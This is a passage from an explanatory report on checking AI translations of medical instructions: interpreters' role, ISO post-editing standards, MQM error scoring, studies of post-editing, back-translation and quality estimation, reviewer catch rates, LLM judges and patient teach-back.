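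An interpreter who corrects the page is doing a translator's work. She has to judge and rewrite written sentences, although her certificate may have tested only speech. Unless she is also a qualified translator, her check doesn't replace the written review that federal rules require, but it is a sensible precaution until that review is done.

Interpreters already do a good deal of written work. In CCHI's 2016 survey, which Eby and colleagues analyzed, 953 respondents said they translate as part of their job and 781 said they don't. The documents they most commonly translated included visit summaries and instructions for care at home. A hospital might want these same documents checked at the bedside, so it would be more realistic to train interpreters for written work than to assume they never do it.

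### Refusing an unsuitable task

An interpreter may refuse to sight translate. AUSIT quotes a model rule for Australian courts that lets her decline if she considers herself not competent, or if the document's length or complexity makes the task too difficult. On the second ground, even an excellent interpreter can refuse a 12-page form, because nobody could translate it aloud reliably at first sight with a patient waiting.

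In its draft code, NCIHC tells the interpreter to consider whether the document is suitable for reading aloud and whether she has the skill and time for it. If it isn't suitable, she can ask whether the hospital has a written translation, or ask staff to explain the relevant parts. The draft sets no maximum length, so she can accept a long but easy page. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes the code as a foundation for judgment, not a list of rigid rules. But a fixed limit of 300 words is easier to defend to an impatient surgeon than a personal judgment.

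As a general rule, professionals may refuse a task if its form makes an adequate check impossible, even if they could do the same work well in another form. The rule also applies to the bedside check. If a surgeon hands Pilar a long AI-translated consent form and wants her approval in five minutes, she should refuse. At 200 words a minute, she would need ten minutes to read 2,000 words of English, and she would still have to read the Spanish and compare the two. If she approved the form anyway, the staff and the patient would believe that someone had checked it.

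If an interpreter refuses, a patient who needs information today may get none, so NCIHC asks interpreters to consider the patient's need to understand the document before they decide. Sometimes Pilar can offer a smaller task that she can do properly. With a long discharge packet, she could compare the page of medicines and doses line by line, and tell the doctor and the patient that she hasn't checked the rest.

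## Reviewing and correcting a machine translation before the patient gets it

A translator at a desk has more time to check a message than Pilar has in an exam room. The federal review clause relies on this kind of check but doesn't describe how to do it. Two international standards do, one for human translation and one for machine translation.

### Revision by a second person

The standard for human translation is ISO 17100, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2015) gives separate names to four kinds of reading:

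- Check: translators reread their own work.
- Revision: someone compares the translation with the source.
- Review: a specialist in the subject reads only the translation.
- Proofreading: someone corrects the revised text before printing.

The word "review" could mislead an American hospital because the federal clause and ISO use it differently. The clause requires a translator to "review" a machine translation for accuracy, which makes sense only if the translator also reads the English. In ISO's vocabulary, a reviewer doesn't compare the two texts, so a hospital that orders a "review" from a translation company could get a check that misses an omitted sentence. The hospital should order revision or, for machine translation, full post-editing.

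According to *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (Barros, 2017), ISO 17100 requires revision, in which a person other than the translator compares the translation with the source and corrects it. The reviser can repeat this, and even have parts retranslated, until satisfied. Revisers need all of a translator's skills and qualifications, plus experience in the subject. The American Translators Association's *Revision and Its Kin* likewise recommends that a reviser be at least as qualified as the translator in both the languages and the subject.

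That advice is hard to apply when software did the translating. A current language model may translate more drug names correctly than a translator who mostly works on contracts, and that translator could replace an accurate but unfamiliar term with a wrong one. Looking up every term before changing it is a sensible precaution.

Not every professional translation gets a second reader. Barros found that the UN's language services in New York had a second person revise only junior translators' work. So when a study compares AI output with "professional translation", it helps to know how many people worked on the professional version.

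### Full and light post-editing

ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) covers the correction of machine translation, which ISO 17100 does not. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing should produce one that is merely comprehensible. The standard sets requirements for the full level and describes the light one in an annex. Before editing starts, the translation provider has to decide whether the text is suitable for machine translation, which depends on the software, the languages, the subject and the style.

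*Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* (Nunziatini and Marg, 2020) summarizes what full post-editing involves. The editor makes sure nothing is missing or added, restructures sentences whose meaning is wrong or unclear, and corrects terminology, grammar, spelling, style and formatting. The editor should also keep as much of the machine's wording as possible. This saves time by discouraging editors from rewriting good sentences to suit their taste, but it also gives them a reason to leave a sentence alone when they have a slight doubt about it.

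"Light" and "full" post-editing refer to the quality of the finished text, so a good machine draft may need only three changes to reach the full level. Nunziatini and Marg, who work for the translation company Welocalize, report that people often take the terms to mean the amount of editing, and so expect a language with good machine output to need only light post-editing. Nunziatini and Marg prefer to agree with each client on which errors are unacceptable. A hospital could use this approach to forbid any error of meaning in a discharge instruction while tolerating a stiff style.

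ISO 18587 doesn't specify how many people must be involved, so one person can correct a machine translation and meet the standard. A human translation needs two people to meet ISO 17100. Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* reports an unresolved debate about whether post-editing counts as revision or as a first translation that still needs a reviser.

An editor who compares a machine-translated sentence with the English and accepts it has checked that sentence, but if she rewrites it, nobody has checked her version. It would be reasonable to have a second translator check every sentence she changed, along with every sentence that contains a dose or a warning.

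Both standards are due for replacement. The published edition of ISO 17100 dates from 2015, with a 2017 amendment, and a second edition is in development. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, expected the new post-editing standard in October 2026, with more on risk assessment and a clause to help managers judge whether a text is suitable. But the German standards body DIN (2026) was still collecting comments on a draft until November 11. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output", a term meant to include generative AI. For now, a hospital's contract should cite ISO 17100:2015 and ISO 18587:2017.

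### What to read first

In *Self-Revision*, Mossop, Hong and Teixeira say that translators checking their own drafts should at minimum reread the whole text, and they rule out scanning and spot checks. There seems to be no good reason to check a machine's draft less thoroughly.

A translator checking the full message doesn't have to start at the top, though. If she begins with the hospital's greeting, she may be interrupted before she reaches the dose. The order below starts with the content where a mistake could do the most harm. It is based on common sense rather than on an experiment.

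1. Read the English alone and mark every drug, dose, negation, time and return warning. Ask the clinician about anything unclear or odd.
2. Compare each marked item with the translation.
3. Compare the two texts sentence by sentence, looking for anything missing or added.
4. Read the translation alone, as the patient will.
5. Compare every corrected sentence with the English again, and look at the final file in case a line has disappeared.

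| Item | What to compare | An error that reads well |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Name, strength and form | Ear drops become eye drops |
| Dose | Number, decimal point and unit | 2.5 mL becomes 25 mL |
| Negation | "Not", "unless", "until", "without" | "Do not eat until the test" becomes "Eat until the test" |
| Time | Interval, duration and date | "Every 6 hours" becomes "6 times a day" |
| Return warning | Each symptom, how bad it has to be, and whom to call | "Call 911" becomes "call the clinic" |

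Reading the English before the translation matters because the translation can influence how a person understands the English. If the English is ambiguous, a translation that gives one meaning without signaling any doubt makes that meaning look like the only one.

### Grading an error

Reviewers need a shared way to record how serious an error is. A widely used scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A linguist marks each error, assigns it a type, and rates its severity as neutral, minor, major or critical. Users can set the penalty points for each rating, and a common choice is 0, 1, 5 and 25.

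Suppose a pediatrician writes: "Give Maya 2.5 mL of amoxicillin twice a day for 10 days. Do not stop the medicine early, even if she feels better. Bring her back right away if she has trouble breathing or a fever that lasts more than two days."

The software produces this Spanish: "Dele a Maya 2.5 mL de amoxicilina cada dos días durante 10 días. No suspenda la medicamento antes de tiempo, aunque se sienta mejor. Tráigala de inmediato si tiene dificultad para respirar o fiebre."

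| Spanish wording | What is wrong | Error type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cada dos días | "Every two days" instead of "twice a day" | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Critical | 25 |
| la medicamento | Wrong grammatical gender | Fluency (grammar) | Minor | 1 |
| o fiebre | Any fever, instead of one lasting more than two days | Accuracy (omission) | Major | 5 |

The total is 31 points. The first error is critical because Maya would get 5 doses of the antibiotic instead of 20.

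The translator should restore the missing words about fever, but the severity of this error is harder to grade. To a linguist, losing half a condition is a major accuracy error. A pediatrician might point out that the result is an unnecessary trip to the hospital, and that for a newborn the Spanish advice would be safer than the English.

To compare texts of different lengths, evaluators divide the points by the number of words. A simple version of the score is:

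100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ words)

The English source has 42 words, so this translation scores about 26 out of 100. If the same three errors were the only ones in a 1,000-word discharge packet, the packet would score 96.9 and pass a threshold of 95, even though Maya's parents would give only a quarter of the antibiotic if they followed it. A packet with 31 harmless grammar mistakes would get the same score. The score is useful for comparing models or tracking quality from month to month, but a hospital also needs a separate rule against sending any document with a critical error.

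### Post-edited and professional translations compared

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, tested post-editing on real hospital text. They took 20 free-text discharge instructions that physicians at a children's hospital had written for individual patients. The texts averaged 75 words and covered the hospital stay, medicines, and when to come back. The researchers removed names and other identifying details, then obtained three versions of each text in Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish:

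- GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest large language model, translated the text from a short prompt, and the researchers used its first answer.
- A professional linguist post-edited GPT-4o's version.
- A different professional linguist translated the English from scratch.

Forty-two bilingual raters (12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers) compared the versions with the English in random order, without knowing how each version was produced. Each language had six to eight raters. Everyone scored meaning, the risk of clinical harm and overall quality from 1 to 5. Only the linguists scored adequacy and fluency.

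Raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, they preferred GPT-4o's version or had no preference. Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, and translating from scratch took 16.8.

| Language | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch | Time saved | Overall quality of post-edited version |
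|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | 81% | Similar to professional |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14% | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | 44% | Higher |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | 61% | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | 81% | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | 45% | Higher |

GPT-4o's unedited translations were much less consistent. They were about as good as the professional translations in Spanish and Bengali, and worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, GPT-4o scored 2.4 for overall quality against 3.6 for the professional translation, and raters preferred it only 5% of the time. After post-editing, its score was 3.9.

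This is good evidence that reviewed AI output can match ordinary professional work. The raters didn't know which version was which, and the linguists among them came from a different company than the translators. But the study covers only 20 short texts from one hospital and makes many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. GPT-4o is also old by now, so a current model would probably need less correction.

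The comparison may also make AI look better than it is. A person reviewed the software's draft of each post-edited text, while the paper describes the professional version as one linguist's translation and mentions no reviser. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having a second reader, regardless of whether software or a person wrote the draft. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare post-editing with the full ISO 17100 process, in which a second linguist revises the first one's work.

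Ratings also don't show how many harmful errors were left, because the average can be good even when an instruction is dangerous. Brewster and colleagues don't report what share of GPT-4o's errors the linguists caught.

*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reviews this study alongside others and concludes that the evidence increasingly favors reviewed post-editing over unedited AI output and fully manual translation. It also cites a 2025 evaluation by Ray and colleagues, who used an MQM-style scheme and found GPT-4o's Spanish versions of pediatric instructions comparable to professional ones. That agrees with Brewster's Spanish result, but it doesn't help a hospital decide how much to trust the software in Somali.

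### Armenian and Somali

The machine drafts were weakest in Armenian and Somali. The Armenian linguist spent 11.2 minutes editing each text, which saved less than two minutes compared with translating it from scratch. Post-editing in Armenian was still worthwhile because raters scored the result above the professional translation.

The Somali texts took only 3.9 minutes each. Raters scored the post-edited versions about the same as the professional translations for meaning, clinical risk and overall quality, but lower for adequacy and fluency. Somali was the only language in which raters didn't favor the post-edited version. They chose it 38.3% of the time and the professional one 42.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

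One possible explanation is under-editing, meaning that the linguist left in errors that needed correction. This is an inference from the times and ratings, and Brewster and colleagues don't draw it. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- Arabic took even less time, at 3.5 minutes, and the post-edited texts matched the professional ones in overall quality.
- Four minutes is enough to read 75 words several times in both languages.
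- The Somali professional translations took 21 minutes each, longer than in any other language, so they may have been unusually careful.
- Only two linguists scored adequacy and fluency in Somali.

Comparing the Somali drafts with the edited texts would help settle the question. Nunziatini and Marg use edit distance, which counts the characters an editor must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If the distance is much lower than usual for that language, or than for other languages in the same project, they look closely at the final translation. A low distance alone doesn't prove careless editing, because changing 25 mL to 2.5 mL adds only one character and may be the most important correction in the document.

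### Why bilingual reviewers miss errors

Bilingual readers can judge the same translation differently. Brewster and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the translations rather than from the raters. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.61 for five of the languages and 0.77 for Armenian. The raters had trained together on sample translations. Rating on a five-point scale is more subjective than finding a wrong dose, but the result suggests that whether a translation passes depends partly on who reads it.

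The draft itself can also mislead a reviewer through what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose the English reads, "Do not drive if this medicine makes you drowsy," and the Spanish draft uses *mareado* (dizzy) for "drowsy." A translator starting from scratch would probably choose a word that means sleepy. A post-editor may accept the draft because it is fluent and dizziness is a common side effect, and a patient who is sleepy but not dizzy could then drive home.

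An experiment could measure this by giving some translators the faulty draft and others only the English. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of those with the draft left "dizzy" in place and 2% of those without it wrote "dizzy" themselves. The draft would then account for the 18-percentage-point difference.

Brewster's results suggest that anchoring does little damage to overall quality, since the post-edited texts generally scored at least as well as translations by linguists who hadn't seen a draft. The results are less informative about rare, serious errors, which have little effect on an average score. Briva-Iglesias also warns that efficiency gains can hide errors.

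A reviewer can reduce the influence of the machine's draft by reading each important English sentence and deciding roughly how to translate it before looking at the draft. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for doses, negations and warnings.

Fatigue is another likely cause of missed errors, but Brewster's study was too short to test it. At 7.1 minutes each, 20 texts take about two hours and 20 minutes, and the Somali set took only 78 minutes. A hospital translator who post-edits for six hours gets through about 50 texts, compared with 21 when translating from scratch. She has to stay alert through more than twice as many documents, and most of what she reads will be correct. Better models could make this harder, because someone who has found no errors in 49 documents may well read the fiftieth less carefully.

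### How many harmful errors remain

The number of documents that still contain a harmful error after review depends on how many documents there are (N), the share that contain a harmful error beforehand (p), and the share of those that reviewers catch and correct (c):

N × p × (1 − c)

Suppose that a hospital translates 1,000 documents, 6% of them contain one harmful error each, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Reviewers correct 48 of the 60 faulty documents, and the other 12 go out to patients. These rates are all assumptions.

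| Documents with a harmful error before review | Share that reviewers catch | Faulty documents sent, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 30 |
| 6% | 80% | 12 |
| 6% | 95% | 3 |
| 2% | 80% | 4 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 |

The last row shows what could happen if a hospital switches to a better model. The model makes a third as many harmful errors, but reviewers catch 50% of them instead of 80%, because the remaining errors are harder to see and the reviewers have relaxed. The hospital still sends out 10 faulty documents, compared with 12 before. It would see only that its reviewers were finding 10 errors instead of 48, which looks like a large improvement.

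The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If they add a harmful error to each of 3 correct documents, the total rises from 12 to 15.

A second reviewer who also caught 80% would reduce the 12 faulty documents to 2 or 3 if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes are probably related, because an error that one good translator missed is likely to be harder than average to spot, and the next translator may miss it for the same reason. If the second reviewer catches only half of the 12, 6 faulty documents still go out.

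### Measuring the catch rate

A hospital can't learn its catch rate from the errors its reviewers report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. One solution is to plant errors, as in the test for job candidates described earlier, but in the reviewers' normal work.

Staff start with translations that several translators have agreed are correct. They insert one harmful error into each, such as a wrong interval, a missing "not" or a plausible but wrong term, and put the files in the review queue under the names of invented patients. Reviewers should know that the hospital does this, but not which files have planted errors. The computer system has to block these files from release in case a reviewer approves one.

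If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, or between 7 and 20 faulty documents in the example above. Finding 160 of 200 would narrow the range to between 74% and 85%. The hospital should also count how often reviewers change something that was right, since a reviewer who rewrites everything will appear to have a high catch rate.

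Errors planted to test reviewers may be easier to find than real ones, because a language model's errors tend to fit the rest of the sentence, while changing a 6 to a 4 by hand creates an obvious mismatch. Good test errors therefore come from the model's own past mistakes, including those found only after a document had passed review.

Another method uses real errors. Two translators review the same machine translations without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose translator A finds 40 harmful errors and translator B finds 36, including 30 that A also found. This suggests that A catches about 83% of all errors (30 ÷ 36), so the estimated total is 48 (40 × 36 ÷ 30). Together they found 46, so both missed about 2.

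This calculation assumes that each translator is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. If both have learned the same wrong medical term, neither will report it, and the estimate will be too optimistic. With 12 such errors, the true total would be 60 instead of 48, and A's catch rate would be 67%. Planted errors can reveal this problem if a specialist chooses terms that translators often confuse. It makes sense to use both methods and to calculate the rates separately for each language and for the beginning and end of a shift.

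### Using the time that post-editing saves

At Brewster's average speeds, translating 1,000 short texts from scratch takes 280 hours and post-editing them takes 118. A hospital could use some of the 162 hours saved for a second review. If that takes 4 minutes per text, it adds 67 hours, and the process is still 95 hours faster than translating from scratch. If the second review reduces the number of faulty texts from 12 to 6, preventing each one takes about 11 hours of a translator's time. That seems reasonable for preventing a wrong dose, but perhaps not for preventing a wrong appointment time.

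The averages don't show how much the languages differ. In Armenian, post-editing saves less than two minutes per text, so adding a 4-minute second review would make the process slower than translating from scratch. When a draft is this poor, the translator should be free to discard it. In Somali, the process would still be 13 minutes faster per text with the second review, and the lower adequacy and fluency scores are a good reason to do one.

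Saving translators' time doesn't necessarily get the document to the patient sooner. Brewster and colleagues counted only the minutes linguists spent working, and excluded preparation and time in the queue. If a file spends three days at a translation company, post-editing shortens that by about 10 minutes. For a patient who leaves in an hour, having a qualified translator free when the draft is ready matters more.

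## Checking a translation without knowing the language

A clinician who can't find a translator has to decide alone whether a machine translation is safe to give to a patient. US rules require a qualified translator to review critical text, so for most medical messages the clinician's decision only holds until that review, but a patient might take the first tablet before then. To check the translation, the clinician can translate it back into English, get a quality score from software, or find out what the patient understood.

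### Back-translation

To back-translate a discharge instruction, a doctor pastes the Spanish into a translation program and compares the resulting English with what she wrote. Some of the errors described earlier would be obvious. "Once veces al día" comes back as "eleven times a day", and "cada dos días", in the instruction for Maya's antibiotic, comes back as "every two days".

Researchers use a stricter process when they translate health questionnaires, because a change in meaning would make answers in different languages impossible to compare. *Use of AI within COA linguistic validation and eCOA migration processes* (McKown, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Two linguists translate the questionnaire separately, and the team merges their versions. Another linguist, who hasn't seen the original, translates the merged version back. A project manager compares the result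 with the original, and an interviewer asks patients how they understand the questions.

A Portuguese project, *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards*, used two back-translators who had not worked on the Portuguese version. A committee that included all the translators then compared the results. In this kind of research, bilingual people answer the questions that back-translation raises, but a doctor translating with a phone has nobody to answer them.

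The main difficulty is that a back-translation involves two translations, and the second can add errors or hide them. The correct Spanish for "Call your doctor" is "Llame a su médico", but *su* can also mean "his" or "her". If the program returns "Call his doctor", the doctor may reject a good translation. Hidden errors are worse. A doctor might write "a one-week clonazepam bridge", jargon for a short course of a seizure drug that covers the patient until other drugs take effect. A literal Spanish version would use *puente*, the word for a bridge over a river. The patient may not understand it, but it comes back as "bridge", the word the doctor wrote.

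*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, summarizes earlier research on back-translation. In one example, a bad translation of "tit for tat" still produced the original phrase when translated back. When researchers compared meaning rather than exact wording, back-translation scores matched human ratings well for whole translation systems but only weakly for single sentences. This is a serious limitation for a doctor, who has to decide about particular sentences.

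### How a quality score becomes a label

Quality estimation software reads the source and the translation and predicts how a person would rate the translation. Developers train it on translations that people have rated or corrected. It doesn't need a correct translation to compare against, so it can score a sentence that nobody has translated before.

A score alone means little to a doctor, so someone has to divide the scale into labeled ranges. Nikita Mehandru and colleagues did this for the experiment in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. Their software, a version of COMET, gave scores from −1 to 1. They asked a bilingual physician to judge 125 sentences from simulated doctor-patient conversations, then chose the cutoffs that best separated good translations from bad ones.

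| Score | Label that physicians saw, in short | Sentences in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 or more | Meaning consistent with the source | 14 |
| 0.072 to 0.101 | Most of the meaning retained | 10 |
| Below 0.072 | Significant parts missing | 4 |

The middle label covers less than 2% of the scale, yet 10 of the 28 sentences fell into it. A tiny change in score could therefore change a sentence's label, and the physicians saw only the label.

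Some later systems have a language model choose the label instead of using cutoffs. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) prompts the model for a score from 0 to 100, one of ten quality classes and a list of errors. One class, "unreliable", is for text that often keeps the meaning but contains critical mistranslations. That description is more useful to a doctor than a number if the model chose the right class.

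### Testing both aids on physicians

The 2023 experiment was the first to compare both aids on the decision a physician faces in practice. The researchers chose 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge instructions, favoring complex sentences and words with several meanings. They translated these into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians rated each translation for adequacy and clinical risk. They judged 15 adequate and 13 inadequate, and found that nine carried at least a moderate risk.

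The 65 participating physicians knew no Chinese. For each sentence, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers asked them to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal risks. The physicians first judged the sentences without help, then judged the same sentences again with one of two aids. The researchers had randomly assigned 35 physicians to use back-translation and 30 to use quality estimation.

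The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards people for being right when they are sure and penalizes them for being wrong when they are sure:

100 × (sum of ±c ÷ 5 over all sentences) ÷ S

Here c is the physician's confidence in a decision and S is the number of sentences. The sign is plus for a correct decision and minus for a wrong one. A decision is correct if the physician gives an adequate translation or withholds an inadequate one. The score runs from −100 to 100.

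| Group | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Back-translation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

Quality estimation improved the score significantly, but back-translation did not. Everyone did the unaided round first, so some of the improvement might come from seeing the sentences a second time. That probably doesn't explain much of it, because the back-translation group also saw them twice and hardly improved.

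Even the better score is low. A physician whose confidence was always 3 would score 8.6 by deciding correctly on 16 of the 28 sentences, and about 19.6 by deciding correctly on 18 or 19.

For dangerous errors, the result was the reverse. This table gives the share of each group that decided correctly on seven of the sentences.

| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Back-translation | Quality estimation |
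|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy drugs, including a clonazepam "bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No driving or alcohol with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding NSAIDs and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

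For the antibiotic instruction, nearly half of the quality estimation group would have given the patient a translation that bilingual physicians considered highly risky. The software's labels help explain this, because it gave the worst label to only two of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk. It rated five as retaining most of the meaning and two as consistent with the source. A long sentence's score may barely drop when the translation loses one detail, even one as important as a dose.

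Both groups mostly missed the error in the warning about NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Perhaps translating the faulty Chinese back into English restored the familiar term. The bilingual physicians rated the risk as mild, but a garbled warning about ibuprofen could be dangerous for a patient with kidney disease or a bleeding ulcer.

Back-translation may also have caught more errors by making physicians more suspicious of all the translations. The quality estimation group did better on adequate translations, while the back-translation group did better on inadequate ones. A physician who withheld all 28 translations would catch every dangerous error but decide correctly only 13 times. Confidence-weighted accuracy counts withholding a harmless sentence as no better than sending a wrong dose. For medicines, a hospital should care more about avoiding wrong doses, which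 favors back-translation.

But false alarms are also a problem, and the experiment used a far higher share of bad translations than doctors would normally see. Nine of its 28 sentences risked significant harm, compared with 8% of Chinese and 2% of Spanish sentences in a 2019 study the paper cites. If 20 of 1,000 sentences were harmful, and doctors using back-translation withheld 90% of those and 30% of the rest, they would withhold 312 sentences, only 18 of them harmful. After enough false alarms, doctors may stop paying attention. The back-translation group already had little confidence in its aid, rating it 1.6 out of 5 for clinical use, while the other group rated quality estimation 2.6.

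### Highlights, explanations and questions

In the 2023 survey, physicians asked for a simple verdict on each translation and an explanation of where the errors were. Researchers have since built tools that do something similar.

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) turns the comparison into questions. The software lists the facts in the English source and writes questions about them, such as "How often should Maya take the medicine?" It answers each question once from the source and once from the back-translation. If the answers are "twice a day" and "every two days", the mismatch shows the doctor what to check. In a simulation on biomedical texts with real translation errors, the method's decisions to accept or reject translations agreed with professional judgments 76% of the time. A score based on comparing the whole back-translation with the source reached 69%, and the other quality estimation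 tools reached 60% to 64%. The method was weak at detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

The same researchers then tested four aids on people. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether 20 translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbor. Half of the translations were safe, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

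| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 65% | 10% |
| Short explanation by a language model | 69% | 13% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% |
| Questions with both answers | 77% | 8% |

Highlighting was the only aid that didn't significantly improve decisions, because a highlighted Spanish word doesn't help someone who can't read it. The explanations changed more minds, but they more often changed a right answer to a wrong one. Participants still rated them highly for helpfulness. Questions did best, although their lead over plain back-translation could be due to chance.

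Back-translation did better here than in the physician experiment, perhaps because the conditions were easier. The researchers planted errors in human translations and used Google Translate only to translate them back. In the physician experiment, Google Translate worked in both directions, so translating back could undo mistakes from the first translation. Even with the best aid, participants got nearly a quarter of their decisions wrong.

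### Language models as judges

A doctor who reads only English can ask a current language model, at any hour, to compare a translation with the English and list every difference. The model can read both texts, so it works much like a bilingual reviewer.

How well this works depends on the language. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, avoids having a model judge foreign text directly, because earlier research found such judgments inconsistent across languages and worst in those with little training material. Instead, the judge compares the original English with a back-translation, which models do more reliably. But the back-translation can still hide errors in the foreign text. Newer models may judge foreign text better, but a hospital would have to test that for each language.

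AI judges also share some weaknesses with human readers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that they sometimes confuse polish with substance, and that small changes in the prompt can make them stricter or more lenient. Questionnaire translators are cautious about AI for similar reasons. McKown and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o beat experienced translators at sorting back-translated text into identical, equivalent or needing review. But only 34% of the specialists they surveyed expected AI to improve that step, and 43% expected it to make the step worse. The group recommends limited use of AI there, under human oversight.

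### Whether a second model repeats the first one's errors

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a different company's model to check a translation changes the result, and found almost no difference. Four leading models of late 2025 translated 22 patient education documents into eight languages. The same model or a different one then translated them back into English, and the researchers measured how close the meaning was to the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.950 with the same model and 0.949 with a different one.

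The researchers conclude that a model's tendency to reverse its own mistakes didn't inflate the scores. That is reasonable for the average document but less convincing for dangerous errors, because they acknowledge that their measure may miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take". If the measure misses such an error, changing the back-translator won't reveal it.

They also found that the four models' translations closely resembled one another, and argued that a model with systematic errors would have stood out. But none would stand out if all four misunderstood the same abbreviation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, more often when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten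 AI judges, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The correlation was higher among the strongest judges, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern between two different kinds of AI judge. None of these results is about medical translation, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

If two judges each miss 20% of harmful errors, even a correlation of 0.21 between their misses nearly doubles the share of errors that get past both. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 20% × 20% = 4%. With the correlation, both miss 0.04 + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 7.4%. The second judge still catches most of the errors that the first one missed.

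The same caution applies to panels of models. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vote on translations of ancient Pali texts, and counted an error when at least two of them reported one. If two models miss the same kind of error, it goes uncounted even when the third reports it. For a discharge instruction, it would be safer to stop the message when any model reports a serious error.

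Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. A hospital could use the planted errors it already needs for testing its human reviewers for this.

### Asking the patient to explain the instruction

The clinician can also check the message after the patient receives it. In teach-back, patients say in their own words what they have to do. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes the steps. The clinician gives the information, then says she wants to check how well she explained it, so that the patient doesn't feel tested. The patient restates the instruction, and the clinician corrects any misunderstanding and asks again until the patient understands.

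This can reveal a mistranslation as well as a misunderstanding. If Maya's mother says she will give the antibiotic every two days, the doctor knows something is wrong and can correct it before they leave, even without knowing whether the software or the mother made the mistake.

The systematic review *Teach-back* found that 95% of the studies it covered reported benefits from teach-back, though most measured learning immediately afterwards. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, only 41% of patients fully understood the changes to their medicines at first. Physicians then used teach-back and a simple one-page summary, and recall improved. The study didn't count how many misunderstandings the physicians corrected, and it can't separate the effect of teach-back from that of the summary.

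Teach-back only works if the patient's answer reaches the doctor accurately. Suppose an app has turned "drowsy" into "dizzy", as in the earlier example. The patient says in Spanish that he won't drive if he is dizzy, and the app translates this as "I won't drive if I'm drowsy". The doctor hears the right answer and doesn't learn that the patient received the wrong instruction. Back-translation can hide an error in the same way. A qualified interpreter would say "dizzy", and the doctor would notice the mistake.

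Even with an interpreter, however, staff may not cover everything. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes a study in which patients with professional interpreters were likely to get complete discharge teaching, yet staff still left out information about medication doses, warning signs and follow-up. In another study, bedside telephone interpreting raised the share of patients who knew the purpose of their medicines from 88% to 97%, but patients felt no better prepared overall.

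When no interpreter is available, patients can show that they understand some instructions by acting them out. Maya's mother could draw 2.5 mL into a syringe and point to the times on a clock. This check doesn't rely on the software, but it won't show whether she knows which symptoms mean she should come back.

### Patient comprehension as the standard

Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* reports a February 2026 Stanford proposal to approve AI translation tools based on "patient comprehension and safety, not merely linguistic accuracy". The proposal comes from several of the researchers who compared the four models. A tool would have to be "non-inferior" to certified human translation, meaning that patients understand their instructions about as well from its output as from the human version. Requirements would be stricter for dangerous medicines. For new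 uses, high-risk uses and languages with little training data, independent bodies would test the tool before hospitals could use it.

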